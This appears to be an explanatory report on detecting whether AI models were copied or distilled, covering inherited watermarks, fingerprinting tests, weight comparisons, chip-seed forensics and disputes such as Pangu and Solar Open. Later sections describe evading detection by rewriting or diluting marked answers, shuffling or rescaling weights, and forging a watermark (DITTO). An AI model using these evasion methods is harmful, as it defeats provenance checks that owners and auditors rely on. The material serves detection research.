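Suppose the proxy gives "grey" a probability of 50%, "overcast" 30%, "wet" 15% and "leaden" 5%, and only "grey" and "leaden" are green. Then $L$ is 0.55, and the push is 0.225 for "grey", 0.0225 for "leaden" and −0.165 for "overcast". An ordinary green list would favour "leaden" as strongly as "grey", so the teacher would write odd words more often.

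The idea comes from antidistillation sampling, which Yash Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025. They also used a proxy, but chose tokens that would make the student perform worse. Xu and colleagues use the same technique to recognise the student.

Tests of the method used 7,473 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 8,192 prompts from open-ended conversations (OASST1) and 674 programming tasks (MBPP). The teachers had 7 billion parameters and the students had 3 billion. Each student was either the same model as the proxy or a Llama model of similar size. The new method generally gave stronger evidence than a green list for the same loss of quality. At one level of accuracy on the mathematics problems, for example, the probability of the student's pattern arising by luck was 0.09 with the green list and 0.01 with the new method.

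In the most realistic test, the student differed from the proxy, and the tester saw only the student's text, not the answers it had trained on. Over 100 trials, antidistillation fingerprinting detected 55% of the students and an ordinary green list detected 24%. Neither method flagged any of 100 students trained on unmarked answers, but with a sample of that size, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

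As the researchers increased the method's strength, the teacher's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from about 80% to 67% and then to 52%. The 55% hit rate came from the setting with 67% accuracy. Few customers would pay for answers that inaccurate, so Xu and colleagues expect a provider to mark only requests that it already suspects. The provider's first guess would then be very important, because a wrongly suspected customer, such as a bank with a million complaints to sort, would be buying worse answers without being told.

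The advantage over a green list also shrank when the researchers tested with the student's own training data. With that data, the two methods did about equally well on the mathematics and programming tasks for students that differed from the proxy. A provider with good logs might therefore gain little from the more elaborate method.

### Finding an inherited watermark by query

Counting green tokens works poorly when the tester can see only the student's text. A faint pattern shows up only after sequences that the student happened to learn, and the student may not write those sequences often. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, present a test from Meta that looks for the pattern in another way. It compares how text marked with each of many keys would change a small model:

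1. The tester has the teacher answer 512 questions using its real key, then again using each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
2. For each key, the tester calculates how a small, unmarked model's weights would have to move to make those answers more likely. This gives one direction per key.
3. The tester puts 1,900 other questions to the suspect and calculates a direction from its answers in the same way.
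4. From all of these, the tester removes the directions that 43 ordinary models have in common, which reflect the subject and the format of the answers.
5. The tester ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's.

For $M$ decoys, the probability of ranking so high by luck is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key}}{M + 1}$$

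For a model that wasn't trained on the teacher's outputs, the real key is no different from the decoys, so each of the 1,000 keys is equally likely to rank first. If the real key ranks first, $p$ is 0.001. The tester doesn't need to know in advance what score such a model would get, because the real key is compared with the decoys.

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students, 50 from each of 24 starting models with between 135 million and 8.2 billion parameters. The students learned mathematical reasoning from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. When the watermark depended on one preceding token, the test caught 79% of the students at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and Sander's older test caught 29%. In a second set of 1,200 students, with a watermark that depended on three preceding tokens, the test caught 45% and Sander's caught 1.3%.

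Most of the students that the new test missed had failed to learn the mathematics, so they were poor copies. The older test sometimes did better on these. For example, students built on the small model Gemma-2-2B solved only about 11% of the problems. With the one-token watermark, the older test caught 88% of these students and the new test caught 7%. The new test also worked on students of a teacher marked with SynthID, the watermark family that includes Claude's. It caught 96% to 100% of them, depending on how many preceding tokens the watermark used, at a 1% false positive rate.

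A positive result from such a test is strong evidence that a model is a copy. If one model in twenty were a copy, a test that detected 45% of copies and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other models would be right about 96% of the models it flagged, compared with 49% for the test in the earlier calculation. But a negative result would be weak evidence that a model is not a copy, because the test would miss more than half of the copies.

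The tester must ask about the subject the student model was trained on. Chang and colleagues used questions from five sources to test 100 student models trained on the same collection of mathematics problems. The table shows how many they detected with each source at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Source of questions | Watermark using one preceding token | Watermark using three |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection, different problems | 100% | 83% |
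| MATH, competition problems | 74% | 38% |
| GSM8K, school problems | 14% | 10% |
| Programming | 5% | 4% |
| Conversation | 1% | 1% |

Even questions about school mathematics were too far from the training data to identify most of the student models. A provider that has traced the accounts that queried its model knows what they asked about and can choose test questions on the same topics, while an outsider would have to guess the topics.

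### Marks in meaning and in scores

Rewording a text can destroy a pattern of word choices. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) introduces PROSE, a method that puts the mark in the meaning of the teacher's sentences instead. The owner chooses a subject and four secret sentence structures that suit the final sentence of an answer. One structure for mathematics relates a calculation to its result, as in "The result comes to 42 after the values are added." A program reduces each sentence to a graph of who or what does what, so a sentence with different words but the same relations counts as a match.

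The owner then fine-tunes the teacher on 500 answers that end with these structures and 500 ordinary answers, so that it uses the structures for the chosen subject and rarely elsewhere. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model ended 98 of 100 mathematics answers this way, but none of 500 answers on five other benchmarks.

To test a suspect, the owner asks it 100 new questions on the subject and counts the matching answers. Three unmarked models had produced no matches in 100 answers each. Since 100 answers are too few to establish a rate of zero, Sun and colleagues assumed that up to 2.95% of an innocent model's answers could match. To keep the chance of wrongly flagging a model below 0.1%, they set the threshold at

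$$100 \times 0.0295 + \sqrt{\frac{100}{2}\ln 1000} \approx 21.5$$

which they rounded up to 22.

They then trained students on 1,000 answers from the marked 3-billion-parameter model. When only 50 of the questions were about mathematics and the rest were general, 57 of the student's 100 test answers carried the mark. With more mathematics questions, the count levelled off at around 90. When none of the questions were about mathematics, the owner could not detect the mark. Five rival methods failed at every proportion of mathematics questions tested. Most of them teach a model to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. The student probably never sees those replies, because a distiller is unlikely to send the secret prompts.

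The distillation result is impressive but narrow. It comes from one small model family, and the training and test questions came from the same mathematics collection. The owner also has to choose a subject that distillers will ask about. The false-positive tests used three ordinary models but no student distilled from an unmarked teacher that happened to favour similar endings, which would be a harder test.

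When a mark resembles normal behaviour, a model already trained as an assistant may have habits that look like it. *Asking Back* (2026), which puts the mark in how the teacher interacts with a user, used raw base models as students for this reason, but most models that a lab would accuse of copying are assistants.

None of these marks can reach a student that learns only from the teacher's scores. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a way to mark such students by hiding a code in the scores. Students trained on them come to favour particular forms of answer and ways of solving a problem. The mark remained detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more than further training did.

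### Testing models that carry no planted mark

A planted mark is useless for a model that was released or distilled before its owner began marking. For such models, a tester can only check whether two models naturally resemble each other more than unrelated models do. Style classifiers compare the models' wording, tests that read the weights compare their internals, and a third approach compares their decisions.

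In 2025 Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena introduced Model Provenance Testing, a hypothesis test for whether a suspect model was derived from a source model. The tester gives both models many unfinished texts and counts how often they continue with the same token. The tester then replaces the suspect with control models that other developers trained independently and repeats the count. The null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the source no more often than the controls do.

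Suppose the suspect agrees with Larch's model on 620 of 1,000 texts, and the closest control agrees on 530. The difference is 9 percentage points, and the standard error is about 2.2, so $z$ is about 4.1. This is strong evidence that the suspect is closer to Larch's model than the control is, but it is evidence of copying only to the extent that the control is a fair comparison. If Larch and Dunlin both trained their models on a large public collection that the controls lacked, the test could give the same result without any copying.

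*STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, July 2026) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions instead. The method starts with 3,000 questions and keeps 40 that the source model gets wrong. The source must give the same wrong answer consistently, with some confidence, when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model must rarely choose that answer. A suspect model that makes the same 40 mistakes is probably related to the source.

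Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is built on Qwen2.5-7B, repeated 39 of the 40 answers that model chose, while the newer and unrelated Qwen3-1.7B repeated 10. The method compares only the chosen options, so the wording of the suspect model's reply doesn't affect the comparison.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 56 published models with up to 14 billion parameters, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. Model Provenance Testing found 19.4%, largely because many of the source and suspect models received prompts in different formats. When all the models received prompts in the same plain format, Model Provenance Testing ranked pairs slightly better overall, but Stemma still found more related pairs at the 1% rate (89.8%, compared with 81.6% for the best rival method).

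In these tests, "related" means that two models share starting weights. The collection includes distilled models, but Zhang and colleagues group each one with the model it was built on, not its teacher. They count a Mistral model trained on a DeepSeek model's answers only as a relative of Mistral. The 87.8% is therefore evidence that Stemma can recognise models built on another model's weights, but not that it could recognise a model that Moonshot trained from its own weights on Claude's answers. The researchers also warn against accusing anyone on the basis of the method alone.

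In *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, Huang, Tong and Chen (2026) tested whether fingerprinting methods can detect distillation. Using models that handle both images and text, they trained 64 students, one for each combination of four teachers, four starting models and four training datasets. Seven existing fingerprints, including four that read the weights or internal activations, did no better than chance at linking the students to their teachers. A distilled student apparently keeps the fingerprint of the model it started as.

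Their own test, DistillTrace, asks how natural the student's answers look to the teacher. For question $i$, the teacher rates its confidence in the suspect's answer, $C(y_i)$, from the probabilities it would have given to each token. It also rates the answers of $b$ reference models, $r_{1,i}$ to $r_{b,i}$, and the tester takes the difference:

$$D_i = C(y_i) - \frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b} C(r_{j,i})$$

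The reference models correct for easy questions, where the teacher would assign a high probability to any model's answer. If the differences are positive more often, and by a larger margin, than chance would explain, this counts as evidence of distillation under the test.

With 200 questions and four reference models, DistillTrace had an AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 33% of the students. That fell to 19% when the suspect could look up documents before answering, 12% when it had a different system prompt, and 10% when its operators changed how it sampled tokens. Operators make choices like these for any commercial product. The test costs under a dollar for 200 questions, but usually only the teacher's owner can run it, because it needs the teacher's token probabilities. It also depends heavily on the reference models. If a suspect writes more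 conventionally than they do, the teacher could assign its text high probabilities even if the suspect never learned from the teacher.

### How a distiller could weaken a mark

A distiller can rewrite the answers before training on them. Anthropic says that light editing probably leaves some of Claude's watermark in place, but that replacing every word removes it. An open model could do the rewriting, though this would take extra computing and lose some accuracy. Chang and colleagues cite work in which a model expanded short answers and summaries into new reasoning traces, which gave a student much of the benefit of the originals. Since a different model writes those traces, they should carry little of the teacher's mark. PROSE survived translation into French and back, but Sun and colleagues translated the marked model's answers during the test and did not try translating answers before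 a student trained on them.

The distiller can also lower the teacher's sampling temperature, which makes the output more predictable and leaves the watermark fewer choices to influence. In Meta's tests with the watermark that used three preceding tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the hit rate from 99% to 51%, at a false positive rate of 1%.

Using several teachers dilutes each one's mark, because each provider has its own key. When marked answers made up a tenth or less of a student's training examples, Meta's test did no better than chance. It detected more than 90% of students once marked answers reached three quarters. The other examples were unmarked answers from the same teacher, but answers from other teachers would probably dilute the mark similarly. A developer who drew equally on ten closed models might escape detection by all ten.

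This weakness benefits innocent developers. The web will gradually fill with marked text from Claude, and anyone who trains on web pages will take in some of it. Such text would be a small share of their training data, so Meta's test would probably not flag them, though a more sensitive test that uses the weights might.

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the test still detected every student after further training with reinforcement learning, at a false positive rate of 5%. Further fine-tuning on unmarked answers made the mark much harder to find in the student's text, although a test that used the student's weights could still detect it. Compressing a student enough to hide the mark also ruined its ability to do mathematics.

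A mark would weaken each time one model learned from another. If 52% of the first student's tokens are green, 10,000 tokens are enough for a $z$ of 4. If a second student learned from the first and inherited a tenth of the excess over 50%, 50.2% of its tokens would be green, and the same result would take a million tokens. Finding the mark would still not show that the second developer had used the original teacher. Thinking Machines released Inkling before Claude's watermark existed, so Inkling is a poor model to test for such a mark.

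All of these experiments used small models. The largest student in Meta's tests had 8.2 billion parameters and learned from 1,900 answers, with little other fine-tuning data to dilute them. Inkling has more than 100 times as many parameters and went through long reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. Meta's test detected 16% of students when fine-tuning could change the least of the model and 100% at one of the larger settings, so large models may absorb a pattern more readily. But a large developer has far more data to dilute the pattern. Without a test on a frontier model whose training data is known, nobody can tell which effect would be stronger.

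### Who holds the key

A watermark protects its owner only while the key is secret. With the key, a distiller could find the marked passages and rewrite only those. Labs therefore keep their keys and detectors private. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, noted on November 20 that most people still could not test for Claude's mark. Anthropic has promised a public service for checking texts, but a distiller could also use it to keep rewriting an answer until the check came back negative.

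The secrecy gives the accuser control of the test. Only the provider can produce the 1,000 sets of marked answers that Meta's method needs, and an accused company could not repeat the calculation. It would have to trust that the provider hadn't tried many keys, subjects and sets of questions and reported only the best match. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a provider that ran 1,000 independent tests on innocent models would expect one false alarm. Chang and colleagues allow the provider to authorise an independent tester. If the provider gave that person the key and named the subject in advance, the result would be much harder to dispute.

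*DITTO* (2025) describes an attack that forges a watermark without knowing its secret key. The attacker trains a student model on marked text, measures how the student's token scores have shifted, and adds the same shift to another model's scores. That model's text then appears to come from the watermarked teacher. If someone published a large amount of this text, a developer who trained on it might seem to have copied a model it had never used.

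No accuser has publicly cited any of these tests. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that companies making such accusations lacked statistically grounded ways to support them. Kimi K3 came out before Claude's watermark, so Anthropic could not use the watermark to settle the dispute over that model.

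## Comparing weights and training records

Because Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, anyone can compare them with another model's, look at what the two models compute on the same text, and search for traces of how K3's training began. Such comparisons can give very strong evidence that one model started from another's weights, but they reveal little about distillation. Most of them need both sets of weights, so outsiders can use those only on pairs of open models.

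### Ways to compare two models

The most direct method takes the same matrix from each model, lists its entries as one long vector, and computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

A model's weights are usually a mix of positive and negative numbers, so multiplying the weights of two independent models pair by pair gives positive and negative products that largely cancel, and the similarity score is close to 0. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a derived model scores close to 1 against its base.

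A copier can defeat this test without retraining the model. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so the copier can shuffle them and rearrange the connected weights to match, which makes the file look unrelated to the original. *FNF* (2026) notes that shuffling and rescaling both evade direct weight comparison without affecting a model's outputs.

An analyst can respond by comparing quantities that shuffling leaves unchanged. In each layer, a model decides how much attention one token should pay to another by using two matrices, the query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$. In simplified form, the decision depends on their product, $M = W_Q W_K^{\top}$. If a copier reorders the model's internal dimensions with a permutation matrix $P$, the product becomes

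$$M' = P M P^{\top}$$

This matrix has the same eigenvalues as $M$. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe what a matrix does regardless of how its dimensions are ordered. *SELF* (2025) builds a fingerprint from the eigenvalues and related singular values of attention weights, and tests it against an attacker who knows exactly how the fingerprint works.

A cruder method uses only the spread of the weights. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculate the standard deviation of all the entries in each layer's query matrix, which gives a curve across the model's layers. They do the same for the key, value and output matrices. They then rescale each curve to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and correlate it with the matching curve from the other model. Shuffling the weights doesn't change their standard deviation, so it doesn't change the curves. But a copier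 could multiply each layer's query matrix by a different number and divide its key matrix by the same number, which would change the shape of both curves while leaving the product $M$ unchanged.

Pruning, which deletes parts of a model to make it smaller, is harder for methods that compare weights to handle. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several methods on Sheared-Llama, a family of models made by pruning Meta's Llama-2-7B and training the results further. Direct comparison found almost no similarity between the weights, and a score based on quantities that shuffling doesn't change stayed below 0.58.

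Methods that compare internal activity did better. One of them, REEF, runs both models on the same prompts and records their activations in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each prompt. After subtracting each column's average, it computes

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 when the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and the models need not be equally wide. REEF's scores for the pruned models varied a good deal. *AttnDiff* (2026) changes one word of a prompt so that its meaning conflicts with the rest, and measures how each model's attention shifts. Descendants of Llama-2-7B shifted in similar ways, and Qwen2.5-7B shifted differently. This method stayed stable on all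 the pruned models.

Someone who copies a model can also make it bigger. The Korean company Upstage openly built its earlier Solar 10.7B from the smaller Mistral 7B by duplicating layers, and *FNF* cites it as an example of old weights in a new structure. An analyst comparing such a pair must first work out which layers correspond.

Independent models can look alike on some of these measures because their developers used similar data. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) further trained two base models, which had different random starting weights, on the same text. A sound method would match each descendant only to its own base. Existing methods largely responded to the similarity of the training text instead, and further training on computer code could evade them. The paper's method relies on biases from the random starting weights, and it identified the right base after training on either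 stories or code. *SeedPrints* reports that even an untrained model favours some tokens over others, in a pattern set by the random seed that produced its weights.

| Comparison | What it survives | What defeats or weakens it | Why independent models can look alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, entry by entry | Fine-tuning | Pruning, shuffling | The entries share a large average value |
| Spread of attention weights by layer | Fine-tuning, shuffling | Rescaling each layer differently | Similar designs and training methods |
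| Internal activations | Fine-tuning, shuffling, some pruning | Further training on very different text | Similar training text |
| Tokenizer vocabulary | Any change to the weights alone | Replacing the tokenizer | Common words, or a shared public tokenizer |

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a more rigorous test that doesn't require guessing how much similarity is normal. It starts from the hypothesis that two models began with independent random weights. If so, and if the models meet certain assumptions about design and training, shuffling one model's neurons gives a model that was just as likely to arise. The tester ranks the real pair's similarity against that of many shuffled versions, much as Meta's watermark test ranks the real key against decoys. This gives the exact probability that a match this close would arise by luck, whatever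 data the developers used. The test found every related pair among 210 pairs of open-weight models.

### Llama 3-V and Pangu Pro MoE

In 2024, a dispute over a much cruder copy ended in an admission. A small team that included two Stanford students released Llama 3-V, which handled images as well as text, as its own work. Users noticed that the model's structure and code closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. MiniCPM's developers then reported that both models could read ancient characters on bamboo slips, an ability MiniCPM had learned from images its developers had labelled and never published. The two models also made the same mistakes. Two members of the team apologised and withdrew Llama 3-V. Huang and colleagues mention the case as an example of unauthorised derivation from an open model.

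Both models used Meta's Llama 3 for language, so matching language weights would not have been evidence of copying. Huang and colleagues found that fingerprints designed for text models produce false matches between separately developed image models that share a language model. The bamboo slips were better evidence because neither model could have learned to read them from a public source.

The July 2025 claim against Huawei was based on statistics. Yoon and colleagues, who call themselves the Honest AGI Community, applied their method to Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. The model is a mixture of experts (MoE), meaning it has many sub-networks and only some of them process each token. They concluded that Huawei had made Pangu by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which means starting a mixture of experts from an ordinary model's weights and then training it further.

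The two models' curves correlated at 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. Most correlations among the twelve models that Yoon and colleagues compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also checked models whose origins were public. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B had almost the same curves as the Llama model that Nvidia had fine-tuned, and a mixture of experts that Alibaba had upcycled from its own Qwen-1.8B also remained strongly similar to the original.

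Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim that month. It said it had developed and trained Pangu on Huawei's Ascend chips, had not built it by further training another company's model, and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

A correlation of 0.927 is unusual enough to need explaining, but it is not proof. Each curve has only one point per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so the points are not independent and smooth curves can match more easily than the correlation implies. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so shared methods can also produce high correlations. Yoon and colleagues call the probability of such a match between independent models extremely low, but twelve models are too few to show how low it is.

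Part of Yoon and colleagues' argument is also circular. They say the fingerprint is robust because it survived Huawei's training on trillions of tokens (13 trillion in one passage of their paper and 15 trillion in another). That training shows robustness only if Pangu started from Qwen, which is the point in dispute. *SeedPrints*, an independent paper, finds existing fingerprints unreliable over large-scale pretraining. Pangu's different tokenizer doesn't settle the dispute either, because Huawei could have replaced the vocabulary and given the unmatched tokens random starting weights, as Yoon and colleagues guess it did.

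A test like Zhu's would be more convincing because it compares the real match with matches between shuffled versions of the same models. Alibaba's licence lets others build on Qwen2.5-14B if they keep its notices, so the dispute was mainly about whether Huawei had described Pangu's origin truthfully.

### Solar Open

On January 1, 2026, Seok-hyun Ko, who runs the Korean start-up Sionic AI, claimed on GitHub that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The South Korean government had selected Solar for a project to build an independent national model, and one of the project's five teams was due to be eliminated that month.

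Ko's main evidence was a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two models' LayerNorm weights, a small set of numbers that rescale the activations inside each layer. Unlike most weights, these are nearly all positive, so they share a large average. For two vectors with means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, standard deviations $s_a$ and $s_b$, and correlation $r$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\mu_a\mu_b + r\,s_a s_b}{\sqrt{\mu_a^2+s_a^2}\,\sqrt{\mu_b^2+s_b^2}}$$

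If both vectors have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, their cosine similarity is 0.96 even when $r$ is zero. A perfect match would raise it only to 1. The score is therefore high mostly because the numbers are positive.

Ko's own company later reached the same conclusion. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* subtracts each vector's average before comparing, which turns cosine similarity into correlation. The correlation between Solar and GLM was about 0.01. Each vector has 4,096 entries, so independent vectors would typically have a correlation within about 0.016 of zero. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which has no connection with either model, also had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 and a correlation of about 0.02 with both.

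To see what a real copy looks like, Sionic AI also compared INTELLECT-3 with GLM-4.5-Air, the model Prime Intellect openly fine-tuned to build it. Their LayerNorm weights had a correlation of nearly 1. This would mean little if Prime Intellect had frozen those weights during fine-tuning, but more than 90% of them had changed slightly in the first few layers.

The near-zero correlation doesn't rule out a copy, because shuffling GLM's dimensions would produce the same result. But in the layer that Sionic AI plotted, Solar's values ran from about 0.2 to 0.8 and GLM's from about 0.5 to 1.0, so shuffling alone can't explain the difference. Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm weights are not enough to decide whether one model derives from another.

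Upstage had responded before this correction. According to Digital Today, chief executive Sung Hoon Kim spoke on January 2 to about 70 people from industry and government, with some 2,000 more watching online. He showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and called the LayerNorm result a statistical illusion.

The disputed weights make up about 0.0004% of the model, and Ko's test did not examine the rest. Kim also took this figure to show that the other 99.9996% is completely different, which does not follow. Kim's tokenizer figures were more useful. GLM has about 150,000 vocabulary entries and Solar has 196,000, and they share about 80,000. Kim gave the overlap as 41% of Solar's vocabulary, and it would be 53% of GLM's. Both are well below the figure Kim gave for tokenizers of the same family, which is more than 70%. But a separate tokenizer can't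 show where the other weights came from.

Ko had also questioned Solar's code. Upstage acknowledged using parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase to make the model easier to run, and corrected its licence notice. A developer can reuse that code and still train a model's weights from scratch.

### Random starting values and the chips that made them

A developer who trains a model from scratch first fills it with random numbers. Training changes nearly all of them, but faint traces of the originals remain. In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, used these traces to investigate which chips were used to create several Chinese models. He published the results in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

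The numbers look random, but a program calculates them from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed with the same settings always gives the same results. A chip divides the work among thousands of parallel threads, each with its own sequence of numbers, so the order of the numbers in a matrix depends on the thread count. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) lists 270,336 threads for the H100 SXM, H200 and H800, from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, and 303,104 or 311,296 for different versions of its newer Blackwell chips.

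In simplified form, with $T$ threads and with threads and positions counted from zero, position $n$ in the matrix receives a number from thread $n \bmod T$. Position 300,000 takes the second number from thread 29,664 on a Hopper chip, but the first number from thread 300,000 on either kind of Blackwell chip. The same seed therefore gives different starting weights on the two generations, though the first 270,336 positions agree.

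To work backwards from a finished model, DePue's team followed these steps:

1. They looked for weights that still resemble their starting values. Some barely change, such as those for reserved tokens that never appear in the training text. Others keep only a weak relationship to where they began.
2. They searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced these traces.
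3. They tested the winning combination, without adjusting it, on weights they had kept out of the search.
4. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, they generated the numbers on physical Blackwell chips and confirmed the match.

A model has so many weights that even a weak correlation between their starting and final values can give a clear result. If the correlation is $r$ across $N$ independent weights, it is about $r\sqrt{N}$ standard deviations above chance. A correlation of just 0.005 across 100 million weights would be 50 standard deviations above chance. The best accidental match among 6 trillion combinations should reach about 8 standard deviations. The strongest evidence for each of the six models that matched Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

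| Lab | Earlier model matching Hopper | Models matching Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) and K3.1-Pro (November 2026) |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) |

The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun matched Hopper. The only known alternative to Blackwell is an AMD chip configured in an unusual way to imitate Blackwell's layout. The team could look for AMD chips because they round one calculation slightly differently from Nvidia chips. Of the 377 surviving values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash that could distinguish the two, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, though DePue considers AMD very unlikely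 for them.

The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained on banned chips* goes further than the evidence. Creating the starting weights takes a tiny fraction of the work of training, and a lab could create them on one machine and train on others. Unemployment Labs says its results support, but don't prove, the inference that labs also used Blackwell chips for training.

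The inference is reasonable because the method's results matched the disclosed hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, which suggests that labs create and train a model on the same kind of chip. But 24 successes are statistically compatible with exceptions in up to about 12% of cases, and a lab with restricted chips has more reason than most to do something unusual. The finding also does not establish that anyone broke the American export controls, because the weights cannot show where the chips were or who owned them, and Chinese companies can rent Blackwell chips abroad.

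The same analysis can show how models are related. K2.5 and K3 match different generations of chip, which is good evidence that K3 is not K2.5 with more training. K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further post-training. If so, the timing in The Information's report about K3.1-Pro and GPT-6 Astra is more plausible, but that is not evidence that Moonshot used Astra's answers.

In principle, someone could look for Qwen's starting values in Pangu's weights. Similar training methods would explain a strong match much less easily than they would explain two similar curves. Still, two labs could begin with some identical numbers without copying anything if they used the same seed, software, chip and matrix sizes, and programmers often choose certain seeds, such as 42.

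### Distilled models

None of these methods would settle whether Moonshot distilled Claude. When a lab trains its own model on Claude's text, the training adjusts that model's weights until its answers resemble Claude's. It doesn't push individual weights towards corresponding weights in Claude, which may not exist because the models can differ in size and design.

Even two models with the same design and identical answers can have unrelated weights. A layer with $n$ interchangeable neurons has $n!$ equivalent arrangements, and nothing steers a student that starts from its own random weights toward the teacher's arrangement. The student also learns from the teacher's text, which contains almost no information about how the teacher's weights produced it.

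DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers from its own R1 model. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compared the distilled model's weights with those of the original Qwen model using Trace, a broad measure of shared origin. The score stayed between 0.999 and 1 for this and every other change tested, including compression, pruning and merging two related models. A finer measure fell after distillation, which shows that the training altered the weights, but it also fell after heavy compression and pruning. An investigator who had only the weights would correctly trace the model to Qwen but would not identify R1 as its teacher.

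Anthropic could privately compare Claude's weights with K3's. A match would be extraordinary, because it would suggest that somebody had obtained Claude's weights. A mismatch would not refute the accusation of distillation, just as Upstage's evidence that it trained Solar from scratch would not show whose answers were in the training data.

### Logs, checkpoints and training data

Training records can settle questions that the finished weights leave open. Suppose Upstage's logs go back to the first step. If Solar was trained from scratch, its loss should begin near $\ln 196{,}000 \approx 12.2$, because an untrained model gives each of the 196,000 tokens in its vocabulary about the same probability. If Solar started from GLM's weights with the original tokenizer, its loss would begin far lower. With a new tokenizer, the loss might also begin high, but it should fall much faster than a randomly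 initialized network's, because most of the model would already be trained.

Checkpoints are better evidence than logs, because anyone can invent a log. An inspector can load a checkpoint, continue training on the recorded data, and see whether the result agrees with the next checkpoint. Upstage showed its records at its own briefing. The evidence would be stronger if an inspector chose which stretch of training to repeat.

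In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud gave the name "Proof-of-Training-Data" to any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights. They suggest that the developer commit to the random seed before training, for example by depositing an encrypted record of it, so that the developer can't later choose a seed to fit a false account. The procedure could also cover the amount of computing used, so it might be useful in disputes about chips as well as data.

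Repeating a training run exactly is difficult. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) shows that different types of chip can produce different weights from the same seed and the same data in the same order. Chips round numbers slightly differently, and the differences grow over many steps. DePue's team used a rounding difference to distinguish Nvidia from AMD chips, but such differences make auditing harder. An auditor who demands an exact match may reject an honest developer, but tolerating small differences gives a dishonest developer room to substitute other data that leads to nearly the same checkpoints.

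If two parties can repeat the training run exactly, they can find the first step where their results differ by checking the middle of the run, then the middle of the half that contains the first difference, and so on. For a run of a million steps, this would take about 20 comparisons, and the parties would then need to examine only that step.

The training data would be the best evidence of distillation. If Dunlin, the invented company accused of copying Larch's model, opened its files to an independent inspector, the inspector could search them for answers recorded in Larch's logs. A long, unusual answer that appeared word for word in both would show that Dunlin had it. The inspector would then need to confirm from the records of the June run that Dunlin trained on it. Finding nothing would be less conclusive, because Dunlin could have reworded the answers or withheld a file.

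A model card, the document that describes a released model, is usually too brief for this, as Inkling's is. A published dataset is more useful because outsiders can search it, but they still need a reason to believe it is complete. Nvidia's released data can show that Chinese models contributed to Nemotron, but showing that nothing else did would require checking the whole training run.

### The Reuters review

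Companies and researchers sometimes describe distillation openly. In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters concluded that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use in China (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

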